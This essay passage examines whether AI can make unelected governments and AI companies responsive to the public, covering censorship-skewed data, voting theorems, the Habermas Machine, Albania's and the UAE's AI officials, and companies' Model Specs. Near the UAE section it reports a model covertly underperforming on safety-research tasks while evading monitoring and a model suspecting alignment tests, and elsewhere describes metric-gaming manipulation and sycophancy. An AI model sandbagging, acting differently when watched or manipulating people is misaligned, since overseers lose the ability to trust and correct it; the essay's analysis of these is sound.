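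People also keep quiet because they fear one another. After the Chinese social network Weibo began showing users' locations, comments on local issues from people in other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post, according to SCCEI's *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*. This was mainly because of hostile replies from other users, not punishment by the state. Using software to count comments might therefore give the false impression that people had lost interest in the rest of the country.

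### What repression does to an autocrat's AI

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested what such silence does to AI. His paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, looks at censorship, where a government needs software that can recognise political dissent. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang started with 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. Yang found that the more repression there had been, the less accurate the AI became, because people had stopped writing the kind of post it needed to learn from. Accuracy fell most during political crises, when people began to say things they had kept to themselves.

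Adding more data of the same kind hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government could not delete, helped considerably. So a government that suppresses speech at home can recover some of the information it loses by learning from people who speak freely elsewhere. The remedy is partial because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that may never appear on Twitter.

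Yang measured how well AI recognises dissent, not how well it learns what people want on pensions or housing. The same reasoning should apply wherever honesty is risky, but much less to problems that are safe to report, such as a broken lift. AI could therefore give an unelected government an accurate picture of everyday complaints and a poor one of opposition to its main policies, and the government might not be able to tell from the data which parts are accurate.

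A ruler who asks a simulated population for its opinion might get back the views of his own state media. A model can't be punished for its answers, but it learns from text written by state media and cautious citizens. Yang and other researchers found that adding a small amount of state-scripted news to a model's training data changed its answers to political questions, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. Fortune (2026) reports that in a test across 37 countries, four commercial models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English.

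A government can be strong even if it knows little about what people want. Police can use cameras to find protesters, for example, without learning what the protesters want. *AI-tocracy* finds that local unrest in China led authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

But surveillance may make the information worse. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are planning to protest, and software identifies 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. The police list would contain 900 real protesters and 9,990 people who had planned nothing. Lian argues in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that rulers can reduce such false alarms only by missing more real opponents. People whom the police question by mistake will presumably be more careful about what they say afterwards, and so will their friends.

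### Is a correct guess a form of consent?

Suppose a government solved all these problems and could predict what everyone wanted. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer can predict the population so well that it needs to interview only one voter to work out the result of an election. Revel and Pénigaud argue that even a very good predictive system should inform decisions but never make them, because inferring people's wishes is different from getting their consent.

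People can consent to a procedure only if they understand it and can see that everyone else does too. Counting ballots is crude, but each voter decides how to mark her ballot and knows that it counts once. A language model turns her words or purchases into a number by a process that neither she nor the operator can follow, so she can't check that she was given the same weight as her neighbour. If the result is wrong, the model can produce a plausible justification, but it can't take responsibility. Claiming to know exactly what the people want is also politically dangerous, because a government can then dismiss its opponents as mistaken about their own wishes.

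Revel and Pénigaud give the best reply to their own argument. Majority voting is also imperfect, and its result depends on the rules, so why not replace it with something more accurate? One could add that elections would also fail a test of informed agreement to every decision, since few voters can explain how their ballots turn into a tax rate, and those who lose must obey laws they voted against. People could even consent to the new system by referendum, as they do to a constitution.

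The reply may be right about measurement, but it is weaker as an argument about control. Suppose a system predicts whether residents want a road toll and is right for 95 in 100 of them. Ana is one of the other five. In a referendum she would vote no, and officials would count her vote as a no. The system records her as a yes, and its operators can cite its high accuracy in their defense. The referendum that introduced the system doesn't help her unless residents can also withdraw their approval later, and they may find it hard to overrule software that they believe predicts what they want better than they can themselves.

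The operators could let Ana correct her entry. If they can refuse the correction, she has no control over what the government assumes she wants. If they have to accept corrections from anybody until the day of the decision, the residents have a vote again, and the software fills in a default answer for those who don't cast one. This would be better than a system that nobody could correct, and it might represent people who never go to the polls. But most residents would probably never look at their entries, and whoever trained the software would strongly influence how they voted.

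## Can AI turn conflicting wishes into decisions?

Even a government that knew exactly what everybody wanted would still have to combine those wishes into one decision, and the result can depend on how it does so. Suppose a town of 100 people owns an empty site. It can leave the site alone (A), build a small park (B) or build a large one (C). The residents rank the plans like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
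| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Under plurality, the rule for electing British members of parliament, each resident votes for one plan and the plan with the most votes wins. The town chooses A with 40 votes, although the other 60 residents like it least. If the top two plans go to a runoff, as in French presidential elections, B drops out, its 25 supporters switch to C, and C wins by 60 to 40. If the town compares the plans two at a time, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B wins.

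Each plan wins under one of the rules, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. An AI system that predicted everyone's ranking perfectly would give the town only this table. It could also make the choice of rule easier to abuse, because an official who wanted A could work out the result under every rule and then announce a plurality vote.

### What the theorems rule out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet four modest conditions. The collective ranking must be consistent, so that if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking may always prevail.

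The town's rules fail in different ways. Under plurality, A beats C by 40 to 35, but removing B from the ballot makes C beat A by 60 to 40. Comparing plans in pairs avoids that problem but can produce a cycle, in which each plan loses to another. Suppose the 35 supporters of the large park think a small one would be a waste of money and would rather have nothing. Then 75 residents prefer A to B, 65 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A.

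Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result in the 1970s, now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that uses people's rankings to pick a single winner, without leaving anything to chance, when at least three options could win. Every such rule either lets one person decide everything or sometimes rewards people for misreporting what they want. In the runoff, for example, the 40 supporters of A get C, their last choice, if they vote honestly. If 11 of them pretend to prefer B, then B and C reach the final, and B wins by 65 to 35. Ordinary voters rarely know enough to try this, but with software that predicted everybody else's vote, they could know exactly when it would work.

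Voting can still work, despite both theorems, when the options lie along a line, such as the size of a park, and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. Comparing the options in pairs then always produces a winner (ties aside), and nobody gains by lying. The original table has this pattern. The pattern breaks down when people care about several things at once, such as the park's size, cost and location.

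The theorems mean that choosing the rule is a political decision and can't be handed to AI as a technical detail. A system told to "find the best compromise" also uses some rule, even if nobody has written it down. Publishing the rule before anyone knows the rankings would stop officials from picking it to get the result they want. But they could still choose which options to list, and under plurality, adding the small park changes the winner from C to A.

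### The Habermas Machine

AI can also write options that nobody had proposed. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built to do this. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

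A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. A language model uses the paragraphs to draft many possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The software simulates an election from the predicted rankings, and repeats this to produce several finalists, which the members rank themselves. The members then privately criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts revisions for another vote. The process takes about 15 minutes.

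Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method. If one option beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons, the method chooses it, so the town would get option B. If three options form a circle, the method ignores the narrowest majority. In the circle above, that is the 60 who prefer C to A, so A would win.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, the researchers formed 75 groups and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more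 informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups, the share in unanimous agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. But groups seemed to converge in much the same way when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the change may be due more to mediation than to AI.

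The statements represented minorities fairly well. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Members' own opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

The team then ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts, and no government had promised to act on its conclusions.

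### Common ground for whom?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews later criticism of the machine. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards it. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of target, training data and voting rule each builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

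In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the voting rule because the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If 51 per cent of the group prefer the insulting one, it wins. The minority weights in the DeepMind experiments are averages, so they guarantee nothing to any particular group.

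Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30 per cent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. Even 2 per cent of members could block the insult, since they would prefer 99 per cent of the drafts. In the town's original vote, the 40 supporters of A could block C, because they all prefer two of the three plans to it, and two-thirds is more than the required 60 per cent. The other 60 residents could block A, leaving only B. The method still depends on the mix of drafts, so whoever trains the model that writes them has some power over what each group can block.

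Scale is another difficulty. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions was accurate. The DeepMind team suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results ten at a time. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. But if 30 per cent of residents hold a minority view and are spread evenly across the tables, they will be outnumbered seven to three at each one. Under majority rule, their view could disappear from all 100 statements before any are combined.

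Participants also never speak to one another. This protects them from social pressure, but the team acknowledges that they may build less trust and empathy than they would face to face. A statement that everyone endorses may still not settle the decision. For example, supporters of the large park and of no park could all agree that the town should spend its money carefully.

### Representing disagreement

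Another approach, from *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), uses a language model to write a few statements that together represent a population, even if they contradict one another. If 60 of 100 people hold one view and 40 another, the five most popular statements might all express the majority's view. A proportional set of five would have three statements for the majority and two for the minority.

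To choose five statements for 100 people, the method has each statement represent 20 of them. The model first searches for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. The software then assigns it to the 20 people predicted to like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, and so on.

A group of 20 or more people is big enough to deserve a statement. Fish and colleagues prove that if everyone in such a group would rate the same statement at, say, 5 or higher, this process assigns at least one of them a statement they rate that high. The guarantee covers every statement the model could have written, but the proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly.

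AI models can predict people's views, but imperfectly. In a trial on abortion policy, 100 Americans described their views at length and rated example statements. A model's predictions of their ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. For pairs of ratings that differed, the model predicted the right order 87 per cent of the time.

The researchers then showed the five statements to another 100 Americans and assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Simply asking the same model for five representative statements did nearly as well, with 78. The more careful method had a clearer advantage on proportionality. The largest group with a shared complaint against its statements had five members, compared with nine for the simpler method, though both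 were well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee.

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the proof to models that make mistakes. The guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. They also limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people in ten hold one opinion, a summary with one sentence for each side is misleading, so their method gives the larger group nine-tenths of the space.

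For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest checking the model's work by letting participants vote on the finished statements alongside ones that other participants wrote, and rejecting the set if the votes show that it ignored a large enough group. This check would work even if the model were biased or somebody had tampered with it.

Of the five abortion statements, three supported a right to abortion, one opposed it, and one expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of hardship. Legislators who read them would know more about what the public thinks and would find it harder to ignore the views of a fifth of the population, but they would still have to write one law.

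### Satisfying the measure

Once a government has chosen a rule, it may want an AI system to pursue the result by itself, which requires a goal that the system can measure. Suppose 600 of a city's 1,000 residents say they are satisfied with its services, and the city tells an AI system to raise that number as cheaply as possible. Repairing broken lifts would satisfy another 100 people and cost $5 million. Sending messages that make broken lifts seem normal would cost $50,000 and lead another 150 people to say they are satisfied. A system that considers only the number and the cost will send the messages.

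The thermostat model of public spending shows why this is hard to detect. If a government spends less on health than people want, it can close the gap by spending more or by persuading people that the current amount is enough. A pollster who asks whether the government should spend more will get the same answer in both cases.

Manipulation can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that learns by trial and error will repeat whatever raised its score. AI may also influence people when its job is only to help them write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that language models from several popular families tilt texts on contested topics in a consistent direction when they draft or improve them. In the paper's simulations, these tilts grew as people influenced one another through a social network, and shifted overall opinion. If a government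 offered residents AI help with their comments and then used AI to summarise those comments, it might partly be measuring the model's leanings.

The Habermas Machine raises a milder version of the problem, because its designers trained it to win endorsement and people's opinions changed while they used it. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured, and found no clear sign that they did, which is reassuring about one kind of influence. Good arguments also change people's minds, so a change of opinion is not in itself an objection to the system. A fairer test is whether people would still accept the change if they knew how the system had caused it.

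A city could score the system against wishes that residents recorded before it began work, but then it would ignore people who had changed their minds for their own reasons. It could stop the system from sending messages to residents and have an independent body run the surveys. These two precautions are more promising, but somebody outside the system has to enforce them. Elected governments also try to change what voters want, but opposition parties and journalists have reasons to expose them. An authority that controlled the AI system, the surveys and the press could make decisions match residents' wishes by changing either one, and outsiders would struggle to show which it had changed.

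### Official jobs for AI

In September 2025 Albania's government appointed an AI system, Diella, as minister responsible for public procurement, according to 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), in *对话｜请人工智能反腐，这个国家用上“AI部长”能奏效吗？* (2026). Diella began as a chatbot that the country's National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prime Minister Edi Rama said that decisions about public tenders would pass to Diella step by step. But a presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he can overrule it, and voters can remove him.

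Diella was meant to reduce corruption by taking decisions away from people who might accept bribes. By September 2026 the agency that built it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula calls Diella a smokescreen in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026). The allegations concern the agency and don't show that the software favoured anyone, but they do show why using a machine that can't take bribes isn't enough, since people still choose its data and criteria. Rama still defended the project that month, telling the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

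The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a closer test of responsiveness without elections, because its cabinet answers to hereditary rulers and voters can't remove it. In September 2026 the cabinet approved an AI adviser with 32 specialised assistants. They analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, recommend what to do and follow up on decisions, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. Ministers still make the decisions. In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform for government AI assistants, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

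A separate system for writing laws was still in development in late November. Mariam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary general, said it would connect legislation with court rulings, public services and the public's opinions, find gaps in the law, and propose drafts for specialists to review. The government hopes to issue laws up to 70 per cent faster and to release the system in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Including public opinion could make the law more responsive, but the government decides which opinions the system collects and what counts as a gap. Residents who dislike a new law also can't vote for people who would repeal it.

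A federal decree-law reported in December 2026 lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions, but AI may not exercise the discretion that the law gives to officials, who remain responsible. Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that people must be told if AI played a substantial part in a decision with legal consequences for them, and that they keep their existing rights to challenge it. A trader could therefore contest a refused licence. The law gives individuals a way to correct particular decisions, but the cabinet writes the detailed rules and can change them.

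In both countries people are supposed to check what the AI produces, which is harder if a model does poor work without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks when they were described as safety research, and 16 per cent when they were described as research into making AI more capable. The company's monitoring mostly missed this. At the model's launch, OpenAI had warned that it would probably be unable to catch deliberate underperformance, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Testing a model before giving it a job may not solve the problem either, because a model that suspects it is being tested might behave differently once it believes its decisions are real. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the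 UK AI Security Institute found that in 96 per cent of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Neither finding comes from government work, and OpenAI says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a specialist reviewing an AI-written bill will find it easier to correct the clauses in it than to notice a better option that the model left out.

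## Are AI companies responsive to the public?

More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies decide how the leading models behave. They decide, for example, whether a chatbot will write a political advertisement and how it will reply to someone who mentions suicide. Users can't vote out the people who make these rules, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are unelected authorities, like Beijing's city government. Unlike Beijing's residents, though, a company's users can easily switch to a rival, and elected governments can overrule the company.

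OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has one that it calls a constitution. In OpenAI's description, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

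### Asking a thousand people

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis to write 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on them, so the average participant voted on only 3 or 4 per cent. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement.

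Suppose one group has 80 members and the other has 20. If 90 per cent of the large group and 50 per cent of the small group accept a statement, it has 82 supporters and scores 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5). If 70 per cent of each group accept another statement, it has only 70 supporters but scores 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), so it ranks higher. The rule therefore protects a small group more than a simple count would.

The public's constitution had 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that this model did as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but later added one principle from the public's, on respect for disability rights.

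Meta's community forums gave people more time to think. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants questioned experts before giving their final answers, which Meta was free to ignore. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) says the forums have since grown into an effort by several companies to ask people around the world how to design AI. Rose used to work at Meta and is enthusiastic about the forums, but he also proposes a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from public input to public oversight.

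OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger attempt to turn opinions into rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI then had an AI model use the Spec to rank the same answers. The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

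The 80 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the rules. Agreement is also only evidence of congruence, not responsiveness, because OpenAI may just happen to share the public's views.

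How OpenAI handled the disagreements is better evidence of responsiveness. It tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested changes, and tested which ones brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the reasons supported the changes. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

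Staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some of them, including one that allowed political content written for a broad audience, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). Participants also wanted erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular people, but the company adopted neither, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports.

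OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political messages is easy to defend, because participants judged one conversation at a time. A message that seems harmless in one conversation could be used for mass manipulation if a campaign sent ten million versions of it. Elected representatives sometimes refuse popular requests for similar reasons, but voters can later remove them, whereas OpenAI's participants did not see the final proposals. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt proposed changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

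Who the participants were matters more than how many there were. A random sample of 1,000 can estimate a billion people's opinions to within about three percentage points. But about a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population, and all could read English. OpenAI also chose the prompts and supplied the answers.

OpenAI has since made more use of this material. It describes a follow-up based on participants' ratings, from −10 to 10, of what a good answer should do. These ratings show how strongly people feel as well as what they prefer. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is investing in public feedback "to help keep humanity in control" of AI. It gave a different reason for reorganising the Spec in October 2026, saying in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more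 consequential actions need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

A company could promise to follow its users' votes. Facebook, now part of Meta, did this in 2009, when it said that votes on its policies would be binding if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012 it proposed to abolish the votes. About 668,000 people voted, 88 per cent of them against the company's proposals, but Facebook had a billion users, so the threshold was some 300 million. The result was therefore not binding, and Facebook went ahead. It had set a threshold that no campaign was likely to reach, and had kept the power to end the system.

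### What the public wants, and what legislatures did

The polls below on Americans' views of AI policy come from the Pew Research Center, from Gallup, and from YouGov on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules.

| Poll | The choice it offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023, about 1,000 people | Slow down AI development, or speed it up | Slow down 72%, speed up 8% |
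| Pew, August 2024, 5,410 adults | Greater worry that government will not go far enough in regulating AI, or that it will go too far | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Gallup, spring 2025, about 3,100 adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | Keep rules 80%, go fast 9% |

The size of the majority depends on the wording. "Safety" and "data security" are attractive words, and the only drawback of going slower included in the Gallup question is slower progress. People might answer differently if it also included delayed medicines or a Chinese lead. But all three majorities are on the same side, and Rose reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue regulation.

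By November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to test commercial AI for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. A Republican budget bill would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December, President Donald Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

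State legislatures did more. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that all 50 considered AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted measures. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks. A year later he signed a weaker one, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

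These laws move policy in the direction the polls favour, but not very far. They leave companies to write their own safety frameworks, and they don't slow development. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. Legislatures can also retreat, as Colorado did when it repealed and replaced the broad AI law it had passed in 2024.

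The polls also don't show that public opinion caused the laws. Legislators heard from researchers, companies and campaigners too, and few Americans are likely to choose a state senator for her views on AI. That gives well-funded groups more room to influence policy, much as electricity companies have where governors appoint the regulator. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. AI companies and their investors are therefore funding both sides of the argument, and the people affected by the models have no vote on that spending.

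The leaders of AI companies have moved closer to the public's view on the pace of AI development, at least in what they say, but their companies have kept releasing stronger models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also backed calls for greater caution that year.

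### "Who elected you?"

In November 2025 Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and their leaders making the decisions on AI. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," Rogelberg reports. He said this discomfort was one reason he had always wanted regulation.

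The remark was in the news again a year later, in Bolt's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), soon after Amodei had denied wanting to hand society's decisions to AI. According to Castro, Amodei said in that denial that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency.

Amodei's position is more qualified than those phrases suggest. He has said representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but he wouldn't give them input now because legislation is so slow. When asked in September 2026 whether he would give his technology to the government, he said a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He preferred oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, though he expected that to take years.

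Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, collects these statements and objects that they leave out the most important decision, whether to build AI at all. Lovely argues that if AI will change society as much as Amodei expects, a democratic process would begin with that question. Amodei and his rivals have already decided to build it, and now ask people how they would adjust the result. Lovely calls consultations such as Anthropic's dressed-up "market research" because the companies decide whether and how to use them.

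That is a fair description of who had the final say in 2023. Lovely's claim that the public would refuse to build advanced AI if it had the chance is less convincing. Polls find large majorities for slower development and more rules, but people can want both without wanting nobody to develop the technology. His point about consent doesn't depend on what the public would have chosen, however, because even if it would have said yes, the companies would have matched its wishes by luck.

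Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. When Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had disrupted a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening legislators into regulating freely available models "out of existence". If he is right, even a call for democratic control can serve a company's interests. But the main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to developers with large revenues, so they do little to hinder small rivals.

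Amodei is like the governor in the earlier example who keeps bus fares low because she likes to please residents. He may mean what he says about democracy, and his company may behave better because of it. But he said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and a safety researcher who resigned that month wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The public has no means of its own to make sure that Amodei acts on his good intentions despite that pressure.

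### Customers, staff and investors

Commercial pressure can also make a company respond to its users. If a chatbot refuses reasonable requests, users can switch to another one instead of waiting four years for an election. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a model they were fond of. Altman promised to bring it back within about a day, faster than most governments reverse an unpopular decision.

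But he brought it back for paying subscribers, and companies generally have most reason to listen to the customers who pay most. CBS News reported that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. Suppose a company earns $80 from businesses and $20 from individuals. A change that made businesses spend 5 per cent more would bring in another $4, so the company could lose a fifth of its revenue from individuals and still break even. In an election, the individuals would probably outnumber the business customers many times over.

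Pleasing users isn't always good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company traced the problem partly to its greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update was responsive in the narrow sense that it gave users more of what they had rated highly, but many of them disliked the result.

Markets are especially bad at conveying a wish for slower progress. A customer might vote to slow down AI but still need the best available model to keep up with her colleagues. If she cancels her subscription, she falls behind and the industry hardly notices. So she pays for the newest model, and the company counts her as a supporter of faster progress. It would misread a million customers in her position the same way. A law could slow all the companies at once, but customers can't bring one about through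 their choice of what to buy.

People who are not customers have even less influence. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Castro, 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77 per cent worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs. Residents who never use a chatbot can't cancel a subscription in protest, so they may have to go to their local council, where they do have a vote.

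Employees have more power than most customers because they are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Staff also know things that outsiders don't. Castro cites reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking in November 2026 whether their companies could safely release some of their most capable models. If those employees refused to work on a release, they might protect the public better than any consultation has. But nobody chose them to represent the public, and their interests can differ from the public's. Many of those who wanted Altman back, for example, also stood to gain from a planned share sale.

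Investors can vote to replace a company's directors, which is the closest thing most companies have to an election, but each investor's voting power depends on how many shares they own. Anthropic has tried to limit investors' control with a trust that can appoint a majority of its board and whose members have no stake in the company. But the trustees choose their own successors, so the trust makes the board less dependent on investors without making it answerable to the public.

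### The case against "democratising AI"

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that developing AI does not in general need the authorisation that a state needs to make law, and that public participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. He also argues that participation would take a lot of time and money, which creates injustice because some people have more of both than others, and that it would focus attention on the technology when the injustice often lies elsewhere. For instance, if a city uses software to decide which families to investigate for benefit fraud, people at a public meeting about the software may never ask whether the city should be investigating so many families.

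Himmelreich thinks it would be better to make the agencies and officials that carry out collective decisions more democratic. He doesn't want to leave the companies alone, so his argument counts more against company forums than against laws such as California's. He and Lovely want very different things, but both suspect that asking the public how a chatbot should behave can distract from larger questions.

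His objection about cost is the easiest to answer, because a company can ask a random sample instead of everybody and pay the participants for their time. Rose suggests that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out how to put them into practice, so that people don't have to judge technical details. But Rose's evidence that this builds trust is thin. He cites a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020, which the country's former digital minister attributes to changes that included new digital tools. But Taiwan also changed its government and handled the start of a pandemic well during those years.

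The claim that participation is redundant assumes that existing institutions already make AI companies responsive to the public. That assumption was hard to defend in the United States while Congress had no law on safety testing, and it is harder to defend for people elsewhere. A default that OpenAI chooses also applies to users in Kenya, but Kenyans can't vote for California's legislators. Their own parliament can regulate what companies do in Kenya, but it has little power over how an American company trains its models. OpenAI's survey included people living in Kenya. Ranking a few chatbot answers may have been the most direct influence on the Model Spec that anyone had offered them, and OpenAI could still refuse what they asked for.

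## Would a wiser ruler justify giving up the vote?

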